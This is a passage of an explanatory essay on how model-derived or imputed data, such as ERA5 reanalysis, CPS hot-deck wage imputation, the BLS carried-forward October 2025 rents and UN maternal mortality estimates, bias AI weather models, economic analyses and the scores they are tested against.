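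The gauge data are a map interpolated from up to 6,995 gauges, which catch too little rain in strong winds. Interpolation and wind losses would both make the map show less heavy rain than fell, so they can't explain why the models predict even less. GraphCast underestimated heavy rain more than AIFS did, although both were trained on ERA5, so the design or training of the model must also contribute to the shortfall.

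### Why a comparison might keep ERA5 anyway

*AIMIP Phase 1* used ERA5 for both training and scoring to find out how the design of an AI climate model affects its behaviour. Eight models from six groups took part, with 1979 to 2014 as the training period and 2015 to 2024 as the test period, though one model kept an older training period that ran into 2016. Using ERA5 throughout is reasonable for this question, because if one group had trained on better rainfall data, nobody could have told whether its success came from the design or the data.

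The rules also banned carbon dioxide as an input to prevent another way of copying the record. Carbon dioxide levels rise so steadily that a model can infer the date from them and learn when individual events, such as major El Niños, occurred.

The choice of reference is a bigger problem when the comparison includes a physics-based model. Most of the AI models had smaller biases against ERA5 than CM4, a climate model from the US agency NOAA, but CM4's developers had never fitted it to ERA5. In ERA5, tropical rain over the central Pacific intensified during the training period. Neither the AI models nor CM4 reproduced this well, but the AIMIP paper says that CM4's mismatch may not be an error. ERA5's rainfall trends don't fully match those in GPCP, a rainfall record based on observations, which the paper calls a more appropriate reference for models like CM4. The same departure from ERA5 could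 therefore be a failure to learn the training data in an AI model but a more realistic result in CM4.

### One network with two rain forecasts

Weather models differ in many ways besides their training data, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate. Google's WeatherNext 3, which appeared in September 2026, comes closer to a controlled test because a single network produces two rain forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko et al., 2026) describes separate output layers, called *heads*, that translate the network's shared internal state into particular quantities. Google trained one rain head on IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rain from satellite microwave and infrared measurements and then calibrates the estimates against gauges. It trained the other on PARDIG, its own estimate of global rainfall.

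The IMERG head did better than the PARDIG head when tested against IMERG. It did worse against a radar-based rainfall product for the United States, and the two were about equal against daily rain-gauge totals. Testing only against IMERG would therefore have led to choosing the wrong head for forecasting rain in the United States.

The size of an improvement also depends on the reference. Rasp and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for probability forecasts for which lower is better. At short lead times, the PARDIG head cut this score by up to 60% compared with Google's previous model and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble when measured against IMERG. The cut was up to 30% against the US radar product and 10% against gauges. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, since the gauge test used 24-hour totals instead of 6-hour ones and the radar covers only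 one country. But IMERG is also the only one of the three references used in training. The paper acknowledges that IMERG may have influenced even the PARDIG forecasts, because the two heads were trained together.

Even the method of interpolating an analysis can favour one model. In a six-week trial in summer 2026, Rasp and colleagues scored the ensemble version of AIFS against two analyses made from the same raw ECMWF fields. Its errors were substantially lower against the analysis on AIFS's own grid than against the one they used for WeatherNext 3.

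### Learning a storm's strength from storm records

The ERA5 reanalysis smooths out the strongest winds of tropical cyclones, and models trained on it tend to forecast weak storms. WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026, still uses ERA5 but adds IBTrACS, an archive of almost 5,000 historical cyclones that experts compiled from observations. The model trained on this archive together with nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data.

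The atmospheric data are maps, while IBTrACS is a table that lists each storm's position, central pressure, maximum wind and radius of strong winds. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, the developers turned the table into maps on the same 0.25° grid. One map gives the chance that a cyclone exists at each point, with a smooth bump around each recorded centre. Other maps hold the storm's properties and apply only where a storm exists. A single network learns to predict the weather maps and the storm maps together. The storm forecast uses the weather forecast, but the storm properties don't feed back into the weather forecast.

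Suppose ERA5 shows winds of at most 70 knots in a storm that IBTrACS lists at 120 knots. A model with only ERA5 as its target learns to forecast 70. WeatherNext Cyclones has both datasets as targets, so it can learn 70 knots as the average wind over a grid box and 120 as the storm's maximum. It can therefore learn the surrounding weather from ERA5 and the storm's strength from IBTrACS.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports an average error in maximum wind of around 11 knots (20 km/h) three days ahead, well below that of HWRF, a specialised US hurricane model. The model's forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure stayed as accurate as those of other leading models for more than a day longer. The model used a grid of about 28 km, and a smaller version of its successor, WeatherNext 2, also did well at 111 km. Google DeepMind says this surprised scientists, who had considered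 fine resolution the main requirement for forecasting intensity. Evidently, a model can forecast intensity well on a coarse grid if it learns from observed intensity.

Weak storms in AI forecasts can also result from the training method, so they are not always inherited errors. Many AI models are trained with *rollout*, in which the model forecasts several steps ahead from its own output and is penalised for the error at each step. A sharp storm in slightly the wrong place incurs a large penalty, so a blurred one can score better. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that a model tuned with rollout badly underestimated storm intensity. Tuning without rollout kept most of the improvement in tracks and greatly reduced the intensity bias. Beyond 36 hours, the model tuned this way forecast intensity better than ECMWF's physics-based system.

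One of the *Nature* referees asked why the model had to be trained on both kinds of data together, since a good weather forecast followed by a separate model for storms might do as well. According to another referee's comment, the developers answered that a two-step system would lose what the network learns from one task and can apply to the other. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at ECMWF, 2026) presents a separate correction for intensity, because AI weather models persistently underestimate storm strength. If such a correction works well enough, joint training may not be necessary for forecasting intensity.

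Some values in the storm records used for training are filled in. IBTrACS gives the reach of strong winds separately for the four quadrants of a storm, and some entries are missing. If at least one quadrant had a value, WeatherNext Cyclones filled the others with the average of those available. If all four were missing, it entered zero, so a 60-knot storm with no entries for the reach of 34-knot winds would be recorded as having no 34-knot winds anywhere. WeatherNext 3 dropped the averaging and enters zero only when the storm's maximum wind is below the relevant threshold, such as 34 knots. It leaves other gaps empty and excludes them from the training score.

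### A separate output for each kind of data

WeatherNext 3 extends the use of multiple targets from storms to several other kinds of data. Each kind has its own target, and the targets range from instrument readings to the output of other AI models. The model still starts from an analysis, but it also takes in the latest images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. This lets it issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours.

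| Output | What it trained on | How those values arose |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather maps | ERA5 and HRES | Data assimilation; the hourly HRES values between analyses are short forecasts |
| Satellite images | Geostationary satellites | Measurements merged onto one grid |
| Rain, first version | IMERG | Satellite estimate calibrated with gauges |
| Rain, second version | PARDIG | AI estimate trained on satellite radar products, with ERA5 or HRES among its inputs |
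| Temperature and dewpoint at any point | Stations, ships and buoys, plus "pseudo-stations" | Readings, plus values interpolated from ERA5 or HRES |
| Cyclones | IBTrACS | Expert records interpolated to every hour |

Rasp and colleagues describe this as training directly on high-quality observations, which avoids known biases in analyses. That is true of the station readings and satellite images, but less true of the rain data, PARDIG, which is derived from a model that uses ERA5 as an input. Even so, PARDIG matched ground radar and gauges substantially better than IMERG did in their preliminary tests. Training that model on a radar-based target apparently corrected much of the error in its inputs.

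**Unseen stations.** The station head combines the network's internal state at a location with the elevation, the time, and whether the point is on land or at sea, so it can forecast for places that have no station. To test this, Rasp and colleagues kept a random 5% of land stations out of training. At short lead times, the temperature score at unseen airport stations was up to 30% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, the previous model, and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The head did only a few percent better at stations it had trained on.

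The same network's ordinary weather maps, which it learned to produce from analyses, were substantially less accurate at those stations. Since both forecasts describe the same predicted weather, most of the difference must come from what the last layers learned to reproduce. The wind results also support this explanation. WeatherNext 3 did not train on wind readings, and its wind forecasts improved by only about 5% at the stations, although noise in the wind measurements also hides part of any gain.

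But the developers froze the rest of the network while they trained the station head, so the model learned from the readings only how to convert an analysis-based forecast into a thermometer reading, not how weather develops. Weather services have made such corrections with separate statistical models for decades, as the paper notes. The advance is that this correction is built into the model and works at places without a station.

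Rasp and colleagues removed any temperature reading more than 5 °C away from ERA5 from their training data, but not from their test data. This filter removes faulty reports, but it also removes correct ones where ERA5 is badly wrong. Suppose buoys on Arctic ice report temperatures that are on average 4 K below ERA5, with a standard deviation of 2 K. The filter would discard 31% of the readings, nearly all of them for being too far below ERA5, and the average difference in the rest would be 3.0 K. A model trained on the remaining observations would still be 1 K too warm. ERA5's own 7.5 K limit, which let the faulty Ethiopian readings through, works in a similar way.

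Most of the stations are in North America and Europe. In early versions of the model, the station head was strongly biased in places such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans because it had few readings there to learn from. Rasp and colleagues therefore added 2,000 pseudo-stations at random points every hour, with temperatures interpolated from ERA5 or HRES. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening results at the unseen stations.

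In 2024 the real data came from about 5,000 airport stations, 15,000 stations in denser regional networks, and 3,000 ship and buoy reports an hour. If every station reported hourly, the pseudo-stations would make up about 8% of the total. They have little influence in Germany, where real stations far outnumber them, but they supply nearly everything the head learns about a remote plateau. The forecast therefore follows the analysis more closely where real stations are sparse. The optimal weighting described earlier would also account for how wrong the analysis is in each place.

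The inputs to the station head do not identify which stations are pseudo-stations. The head can partly infer this from location, but a user sees one seamless temperature map that approximates thermometer readings in some regions and ECMWF's analyses in others. The developers created the pseudo-stations themselves, so they could easily have labeled them. It is uncertain whether labels would have improved the forecasts, because in regions with only pseudo-stations the network would have no thermometer readings for comparison.

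The test at unseen stations is weak evidence of how well the model performs in regions with few or no stations. The test stations were chosen at random, so most have neighbours in the training set and hardly any are in places like a remote plateau. The reported drop in bias also needs careful interpretation, because where there are no stations, the obvious reference is the analysis, and a head trained on values from the analysis is bound to move closer to it.

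### A forecast system without a reanalysis

ECMWF, which produces ERA5, is also trying to forecast without it. Its approach, direct observation prediction, trains a network to predict future instrument readings from past ones. In *GraphDOP* (2024), the first full version, both the inputs and the outputs were observations, such as radiation measured by satellites and temperatures and winds measured by conventional instruments. The network learned without analyses, gridded climate averages or physics-based forecasts, so it had to infer from the observations how satellite radiation relates to air temperature, a relationship that physics-based assimilation builds in. McNally, Lessig and colleagues called the results the first skilful forecasts of this kind for the medium range, roughly 3 to 15 days ahead.

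The newer AIFS-DOP applies the method within ECMWF's AIFS software. It can reconstruct past weather as well as forecast, and ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a trial record for 1981 to 2022. Every six hours, the model uses the preceding 30 hours of observations to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid of about 112 km. Once trained, it produced all 42 years in one working day.

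ECMWF checked the record against observations that had gone into neither the model's training nor ERA5, so this test wasn't circular. When both records had the same resolution, the model's errors for winds high in the atmosphere were close to ERA5's. For some surface variables, its errors fell between those of ERA5 and ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim. The model reached this accuracy without training on reanalysis data or using equations of motion.

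The faults are considerable, however:

- Humidity is too high in very dry air, including the polar regions and the stratosphere.
- Small-scale motion is too weak, and so are hurricanes, which a grid of 112 km makes likely.
- The record reproduces some features of the north-south circulation less well than ERA5 does.
- Temperatures differ more from ERA5 in parts of the polar regions. (With only these two records, nobody can say which is wrong there.)

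Because these errors have different causes from ERA5's, the record is useful even where it is less accurate. Unlike AI models trained on ERA5, AIFS-DOP didn't learn from ECMWF's forecast model, so where its record disagrees with ERA5, that model's biases are one possible explanation to test. The two records are only partly independent, because both use observations from many of the same satellites and balloons, and a faulty instrument could cause the same error in both.

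ECMWF expects ERA5 and the coming ERA6 to remain the main training data for AI forecasting, and it doesn't present AIFS-DOP as a replacement. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts based on analyses and forecasts based on observations as parallel, complementary streams. How the two approaches compare is still unsettled.

### What model-derived fields contribute

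Reanalyses contain physical knowledge as well as errors. *Learning from nature* (2025), a study of GraphDOP, points out that a network trained on analyses also learns the physical relationships that assimilation used to fill the gaps. A network trained only on observations has to learn these relationships from the observations, which is hard where there are few instruments.

Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space*, measured how much ERA5 adds to a forecast based on satellite images. They trained two versions of a network to predict images from GOES-East, a US weather satellite, over about a fifth of the Earth's surface at ten-minute intervals. One version received only past images and fixed geographic data, while the other also received ERA5's winds, temperatures and humidity. Both had to predict the satellite's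 measurements, so neither gained anything by reproducing ERA5.

In tests from June and July 2025, the version with ERA5 had smaller errors in cloud-top temperature at every lead time up to 12 hours. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and Kimpara and colleagues call ERA5's contribution minor compared with that of the images. At longer lead times, however, the version without ERA5 was better at placing the highest clouds, for reasons the team couldn't determine.

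Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated ERA5's value. The network received ERA5 fields for the hours it was forecasting, and those fields incorporated observations made after the forecast began. A real forecaster would have only a forecast for those hours, so the team calls its estimate slightly optimistic. ERA5 also supplied information about weather entering from outside the satellite's view, which a global system would not need because it would have no such edge. The main scores exclude the western edge, where this information matters most, and the gap between the versions was larger when the edge was included.

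On the other hand, the training method probably kept the network from using ERA5 fully. The network learned to predict only ten minutes ahead, which it could do almost entirely from the previous image, so it had little to gain from learning how winds and humidity shape clouds over several hours. After about six hours, the version with ERA5 did worse than a physics-based weather model, although its large-scale information was at least as good. Kimpara and colleagues suggest training over longer periods with a score for probability forecasts, which wouldn't reward blurring. The small improvement shows that ERA5 contains useful information, but how much will be unclear until someone tries their approach.

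The experiment used ERA5 as an input, not as a training target, which limits the harm from its errors. If an input is always 4 K too warm and the target is a correct reading, the network can learn to subtract 4 K. Hossain and colleagues' Arctic network did much the same when it predicted expedition measurements from ERA5 variables. If the *target* is 4 K too warm, training penalises the network for making that correction. Developers can therefore use much of the weather information in a reanalysis without adopting its biases, as long as they have enough observations to serve as targets. WeatherNext 3's developers didn't have enough over the Andes and the Himalayas, so they had to use the analysis as the target there too.

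## Imputed wages and prices

Economic data also contain model-derived training targets, often produced by rules simple enough that their effects can be worked out by hand. In the US Current Population Survey (CPS), the Census Bureau fills in missing pay with the pay of a similar respondent. In the consumer price index for October 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reused April's rents because a government shutdown had stopped its surveys. Both agencies followed documented procedures that put false patterns into the data.

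### How the Census Bureau fills in a wage

Each month, the Census Bureau asks roughly a quarter of the CPS sample what they usually earn in a week. *Five Decades of Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* (Macpherson and Hirsch, 2021) reports that about a third of those asked refuse or say they can't answer. The bureau fills these gaps by hot deck imputation.

The bureau chooses each donor, the respondent whose wage it copies, by seven characteristics: sex, age, race, education, occupation, hours, and whether they receive tips, commissions or overtime. From 1998 to 2002 the possible combinations made 14,976 cells (Bollinger and Hirsch, 2012, *Is Earnings Nonresponse Ignorable*). Each cell held only the wage of the latest respondent with those characteristics. If nobody in a cell had answered that month, the bureau used a wage from an earlier month or even an earlier year, so a worker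 with an unusual combination of characteristics could be assigned an out-of-date wage.

Union membership isn't among the seven characteristics. Since most workers don't belong to a union, most union members who leave the question blank receive a nonunion wage.

### Why the union gap shrinks

Suppose nonunion workers earn 100 on average and otherwise similar union workers earn 120, so the true gap is 20 points. One worker in ten belongs to a union, and 30% of each group don't state their wage. If the bureau picks donors without regard to union membership, a tenth of them will be union members whichever group receives the wage. The average imputed wage is then 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 100 = 102 for both groups, and the averages in the file are

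union: 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 102 = 114.6

nonunion: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 102 = 100.6

The measured gap is 14 points. To get the general rule, let G be the true gap, p the share of wages imputed and u the share of donors who are union members. Measured from the true nonunion average, the union average in the file is (1 − p)G + puG and the nonunion average is puG. Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − p)G

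The u cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how common unions are. The file mixes reported wages, which contain the whole union wage gap, with imputed wages, which contain none of it.

The gap would shrink even if the people who don't answer were a perfectly random sample. The overall average in the example is exactly right, at 102, so checking the imputation by comparing overall averages would not reveal the problem.

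Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation*, named this effect *match bias* and derived a more general version. The share of the gap that disappears is

p₁(1 − d₁) + p₂d₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the imputed shares among union and nonunion workers, and d₁ and d₂ are the shares of each group's donors who are union members. Union members cluster in certain occupations, so matching on occupation raises d₁ above d₂. If 20% of union members' donors belonged to a union and 9% of other workers' donors did, the measured gap would be 14.7 points instead of 14. But labour economists usually compare workers within the same occupation, and that comparison takes away the advantage.

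### What the studies found

When Hirsch and Schumacher wrote, about 30% of CPS workers had imputed earnings, and they found that recent estimates of the union wage gap were about five percentage points too low. *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects* (Hirsch 2003) gives their private-sector figures for 2001. The gap was 0.13 log points (about 14%) with imputed wages included and 0.18 (about 20%) without them. The simple formula gives 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126, close to the 0.13 estimated with imputed wages. Labour economists had settled on a union premium of around 15%, which Hirsch argues was too low.

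Some errors remain after imputed wages are left out. Some workers give the wrong answer about union membership, and an imputation flag doesn't identify these errors because the answers are observed values. A check against employers' answers in 1977 suggested an error rate of 2.5 to 3%, and Hirsch assumes 2%. Only about 9% of private-sector workers were recorded as union members in 2001, so at that rate about a fifth of the recorded members weren't members. Correcting for this raises the estimated gap from 0.18 to 0.24. It would be 0.21 with an error rate of 1% and 0.28 with 3%, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

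Match bias also affects estimates for characteristics other than union membership. Bollinger and Hirsch (2006), in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, extended the analysis to characteristics that the bureau matches only roughly. In their data, 28.7% of wages were imputed, and including the imputed values cut the estimated union effect by more than 25%. The estimated effects of being foreign-born, married or Hispanic shrank by similar proportions.

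Rough matching can shrink the measured wage gap between education levels. The bureau used only three education groups, one of which ran from a high school diploma to some college short of a bachelor's degree. If a man with a two-year associate degree didn't state his wage, the bureau could therefore give him the wage of someone who had stopped at high school. In Bollinger and Hirsch's 2012 data, men with an associate degree earned 0.127 log points more than high school graduates when the sample contained only reported wages, and 0.093 more when it included imputed ones. The estimate for a bachelor's degree barely changed, from 0.301 to 0.296, because that degree is in a different group from a high school diploma.

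Imputation flattens the differences within each group and exaggerates the jumps between groups. A flexible machine-learning model can easily fit such jumps, so it could learn the bureau's cell boundaries as if they were features of the labour market.

### Changes in pay that never happened

The bias also changes over time because the share of imputed wages changes. The CPS earnings files left missing wages blank until 1979, when they began to include imputed ones, and the measured union wage gap dropped. H. Gregg Lewis, the leading authority on union wage effects, unknowingly included the imputed wages in his estimate for 1979. According to Macpherson and Hirsch, he distrusted the result and played it down. Richard Freeman, another labour economist, was also sceptical because union contracts of the period contained no wage concessions that could explain the drop. Hirsch and Schumacher eventually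 traced most of it to the change in the files.

About 15% of workers had imputed earnings between 1979 and 1993, and the share rose sharply after the survey was redesigned in 1994. Even if the true gap had stayed at 20 points throughout, this increase would have reduced the measured gap from 17 points to about 13 by the time a third of wages were imputed. By the corrected estimates, the true gap did fall, from 0.23 log points in 1984 to 0.18 in 2001, but the uncorrected series exaggerates the decline.

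Flags could not have prevented the confusion in some years, because they were wrong or missing. From 1989 to 1993 the allocation flag marked only about a fifth of the imputed wages, and there were no valid flags for 1994 and most of 1995. Hirsch and Schumacher identified imputed wages in the 1989 to 1993 data by checking whether the unedited answer was blank. Nobody can tell reported and imputed wages apart for 1994 and 1995, so Unionstats' *Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps*, an online database that otherwise leaves out imputed wages, keeps them for those two years and adjusts the estimates.

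High wages have a similar problem. To protect privacy, the CPS used to record anyone who earned more than $2,885 a week as earning exactly that. In April 2023 the Census Bureau began to record each of the top 3% of earners as earning the group's average wage instead, which has come to about $9,300. The Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) found that average real pay in the best-paid quarter of workers then seemed to grow by as much as 17% a year. Median pay in the same quarter grew at a roughly steady rate from mid-2023 to mid-2025. A model trained on the individual wages would overestimate pay growth among high earners, because most of the apparent surge came from the new recording rule.

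### Dropping, reweighting or using the flag

The simplest remedy is to drop the imputed wages. Unionstats does this for every year it can, and so does the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker*, a widely used measure of pay growth. However, dropping them changes the mix of workers, because some groups, such as people in large cities, are less likely to state their wages than others, such as people in rural areas. Reweighting corrects this by weighting each respondent by one divided by the chance that someone like them responds. If 80% of rural workers and 60% of city workers answered, each rural respondent would count as 1.25 workers and each city respondent as 1.67. Bollinger and Hirsch (2006) call reweighting an attractive approach.

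An analyst who needs every row can redo the imputation with union membership among the matching variables. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − p also approximately corrects it, and in the example this turns 14 points back into 20.

An analyst could instead train a machine-learning model on all the rows, with the imputation flag as an input. The flag helps only if the model can learn a separate union effect for each kind of wage, which a decision tree can do by splitting on the flag first. The analyst can then request predictions with the flag set to "reported". If the flag can only add or subtract a fixed amount, the model still learns a gap of 14 points, which is an average of the 20-point gap among reported wages and the gap of zero among imputed ones.

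Imputed wages in the test data also distort scores. In the mixed file, the best-scoring prediction for a union member is 114.6, so a model that gives the correct figure of 120 scores worse. The same problem arises when a weather model is scored against the reanalysis it was trained on. It can also affect machine-learning benchmarks that use census microdata. For example, folktables uses the American Community Survey, a much larger survey in which about 20% of earnings were missing by 2018. Anyone who wants to exclude imputed values from the test needs the flags to find them.

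### When the people who don't answer are different

Dropping and reweighting both assume that people who don't state their wages earn about as much as similar people who do. Bollinger and Hirsch tested this in 2012 using a seasonal change in response rates. Supervisors judge interviewers largely on their work around February and March, so interviewers seem to try harder then, and the share of missing wages falls from about 35% to 30%. The extra answers come from people who would not otherwise have stated their wages, so they give some indication of what nonrespondents earn.

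By this method, relying on respondents alone understates men's average pay by about 9% and women's by about 2%. The correction hardly changed the relationships between pay and other characteristics. The estimated effect of an associate degree on men's pay was 0.120 after the correction, close to the 0.127 from respondents alone and well above the 0.093 from the file with imputed wages. They conclude that dropping imputed wages is usually good enough for estimating how pay varies with education or union membership, but can give the wrong average.

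Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Trouble in the Tails*, linking answers to the CPS's annual March supplement with Social Security earnings records for 2005 to 2010. This gave them an anchor sample of earnings figures for many of the people who hadn't reported their own. On average, men who didn't answer earned slightly more than those who did, and women slightly less. The effect on overall averages was small, which casts doubt on the earlier 9%. The linked records deserve more trust than that figure, which came from a statistical model that assumed normally distributed errors. Bollinger and Hirsch had themselves warned that their estimates of average pay might depend on this assumption.

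But the same records show that the lowest and highest earners are the least likely to answer, even after accounting for their recorded characteristics. Dropping the imputed wages therefore removes too many people at both extremes. Among very high or very low earners, this can bias estimated pay gaps by sex, race or education by more than 20%. Missing answers also account for a third to a half of the difference in measured inequality between the CPS and the tax records. Reweighting can't correct this, because the weights depend on recorded characteristics, while nonresponse also depends on the wage itself. Training on respondents only is safe for a model that predicts typical pay, but not for one that predicts the chance of very low or very high pay, unless it also models who chooses to respond, as Bollinger and colleagues recommend.

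Some households don't respond to the survey at all. The Census Bureau (2024) linked sampled addresses to employers' tax forms and found that the median earnings of responding and nonresponding households differed significantly in every year from 2020 to 2024. In most of those years, the difference was larger than in 2017 to 2019. Nonresponding households have no rows in the file, so no flag can mark their absence.

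### A month without rents

In the second case, a single missing month of rent data affects the whole country's inflation figures. US government agencies closed or cut back from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and BLS collected no rents for October.

Rents enter the consumer price index in an unusual way. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year, one in January and July, the next in February and August, and so on. It then calculates

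new index = last month's index × (rents now ÷ rents six months ago)^(1/6)

The sixth root converts a six-month change into an average monthly change. BLS uses the same homes to calculate *owners' equivalent rent*, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, but gives more weight to areas where many people own their homes.

In October 2025 it was the turn of the April panel. BLS copied the April rents into October, which made the ratio exactly 1, so the index for owners' equivalent rent stayed at its September level of 431.246. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a comparison with other ways of filling the gap:

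- **Backcast** uses November's change for October as well.
- **Interpolation** uses the average of the September and November changes.
- **Forecast** uses the average change for the April panel since 2021.
- **Categorical average** looks at how often rents in that panel rose, fell or stayed the same in the past, and randomly assigns each home one of the three with an average change to match. BLS ran it with and without its usual adjustment for the ageing of buildings.

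| Method | October 2025 index | Rise in October | 12-month inflation in October | Rise in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry forward (used by BLS) | 431.246 | 0.00% | 3.29% | 0.47% |
| Interpolation | 432.414 | 0.27% | 3.57% | 0.20% |
| Backcast | 432.722 | 0.34% | 3.65% | 0.13% |
| Forecast | 433.058 | 0.42% | 3.73% | 0.05% |
| Categorical average, no age adjustment | 433.258 | 0.47% | 3.78% | 0.00% |
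| Categorical average, age adjustment | 433.786 | 0.59% | 3.90% | −0.13% |

The large rise in April 2026 follows from the formula. BLS surveyed the panel again and compared its rents with those on file for October, which had been carried forward from April 2025. A full year of increases therefore went through a calculation designed for six months. If the panel's rents had risen 1.4% in each half-year, the index would normally have risen 0.23% in October and 0.23% in April. With the April 2025 rents carried forward, it would have stayed flat in October and risen 0.46% in April, close to the actual 0.47%. Afterwards the level was right again, and all six versions ended within 0.01% of one another.

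In every row of the table, the October and April changes add up to about 0.47%. The April 2026 rents show how much the panel's rents rose over the whole year, but not how much of that rise came before October. So the alternatives are guesses too, and the last one produces a fall in April that probably didn't happen either. A rise of exactly zero in October is still the least believable figure, and BLS called it "an unlikely economic reality".

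A model trained on the unlabeled carried-forward series would have two events in its data that never happened: a month when housing costs stopped rising nationwide and a month when they rose about twice as fast as usual. It might also learn that a freeze leads to a jump six months later. If its inputs included news of the shutdown, it could reasonably connect the freeze to the shutdown, even though rents kept rising while the survey was stopped.

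### How far the missing month spreads

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, official tables show a dash and a footnote for October 2025, so 431.246 is only a working value. A forecasting program that needs a complete series would have to fill the gap itself, and carrying the last value forward would produce 431.246 again.

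A useful label would have to cover the frozen October level and every value calculated from it. BLS calculated the November index by applying November's change to the October level, then calculated each later month from the one before. From November to March, the published levels for owners' equivalent rent were about 0.3% to 0.6% below the alternatives, even though BLS had collected rents in all five months. Twelve-month inflation was too low by a similar amount. It should then be too high from November 2026 to March 2027, when those low levels become the base for comparison, unless BLS revises them.

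The shutdown also left BLS without October and November data on what households buy, which it uses to decide how much each item counts in the index. After consulting two expert panels, BLS chose to adjust the weights of the survey answers it did have, according to its page *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*. One panel noted that highly seasonal goods, such as turkeys, would need a more sophisticated method if accuracy mattered. Reweighting answers from the rest of the year cannot recover what people spent on Thanksgiving dinner, because that spending fell in the missing months.

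### Why BLS carried the rents forward

BLS normally estimates a missing rent from the rent changes in similar homes that it surveyed in the same month. In October it surveyed no such homes, so it used carrying forward, the last resort in its usual procedure.

BLS considered collecting October's rents late, but its staff couldn't gather two months of data in two weeks, and its survey isn't designed to ask people about the past. It also had reasons not to adopt a better estimate. Changing the method at the last minute might have looked like manipulating a politically sensitive number. BLS had built and tested its software for the existing procedure, and a change of this size would have required public notice and a comment period. Any of this would have delayed the November figures further.

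These are good reasons for an agency that has to publish quickly and keep the public's trust, but they have little to do with which number is most accurate. Someone preparing training data years later doesn't face those pressures and can use the later rents, or leave October empty and exclude the April change from training.

BLS itself used a different October value to estimate seasonal patterns. This required an unbroken series, so it filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. For owners' equivalent rent, that rule would give 431.98, which is higher than the frozen value but lower than every alternative in the table, because the November index was itself too low.

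The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland needed October 2025 figures for a model that estimates current inflation before the official data come out. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that the bank used the model's estimates of October inflation, as of 17 December, for the overall index and the core index, which excludes food and energy. The bank calculated October price levels from these estimates, then calculated November inflation as the change from those levels to the November levels that BLS had published.

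This makes the two estimates depend on each other. Suppose the published index rose by 0.4% between September and November, and the model estimated a rise of 0.3% for October. November's inflation would be calculated as 0.1%. If prices had actually risen by 0.2% in October, both months would be wrong by 0.1 points, in opposite directions. The published November level also includes the frozen rents, so November's inflation would look too low even with a perfect October estimate.

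The Cleveland Fed feeds both figures back into the model to estimate inflation in later months, so part of the model's input is its own earlier output. The bank clearly labels the figures as "model-dependent and not official monthly inflation readings".

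## Country statistics filled in by models

When a US worker leaves the wage question blank, the Census Bureau can copy a similar worker's answer. International agencies may have much less data, because a whole country can go a decade without usable records. Users still want a figure for every country and year, so the agencies estimate the missing figures from quantities they know more about, such as national income.

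### Maternal deaths estimated from income

The maternal mortality ratio is the number of women who die of causes related to pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births. WHO (2025) gives the United Nations' estimates for 195 countries and territories from 2000 to 2023. In countries with reliable death registration, the estimates closely follow the registered deaths. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 70% of the world's maternal deaths, has little registration data. Of the region's 1,063 country-years of data since 1985, 915 come from household surveys and 92 from registration.

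The UN's model starts with a regression. It predicts the share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 that have maternal causes, using GDP per person, the fertility rate and the share of births with a skilled attendant. Leaving aside deaths related to HIV, which the model handles separately, it then converts the share into a ratio:

expected ratio = share × deaths of women aged 15–49 ÷ live births

If the share is 10% in a country with 10,000 such deaths and 400,000 births, the expected ratio is 250 per 100,000.

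Next, the model multiplies the expected ratio by a factor that depends on the country's own data. If a good survey points to a ratio of 300, the factor rises toward 1.2. Without data, it stays around 1, and the three predictors determine the trend. In WHO's example, a country has a single survey, covering 2005 to 2012, so the country's estimates for later years depend on the predictors. If a country has no data on maternal deaths, the model uses its region's baseline.

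Some of the other inputs also come from models. The UN's population division lacked good enough death records for 117 of 237 countries and areas, so it used standard mortality patterns for them. The group that makes the maternal estimates also filled some gaps in the GDP data. In the worst case, the published ratio combines a share predicted from estimated GDP with estimated deaths and births.

### Finding the effect of income a second time

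Suppose a researcher downloads a table like this to find out whether richer countries have fewer maternal deaths. To keep things simple, say the agency has data for half the countries, and income explains half the variation among them. For every other country, the agency enters the value on the fitted line. These values have no scatter, so if incomes vary equally in both halves, the share of variation that income explains in the whole table is

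0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%

The standard error of the slope is half what the observed countries alone would give, because the table has twice as many countries and half the unexplained variance. If the agency fills in a share m of the table, the standard error shrinks to 1 − m times its proper size. The researcher seems to have much stronger evidence, but the filled-in values add no new death counts.

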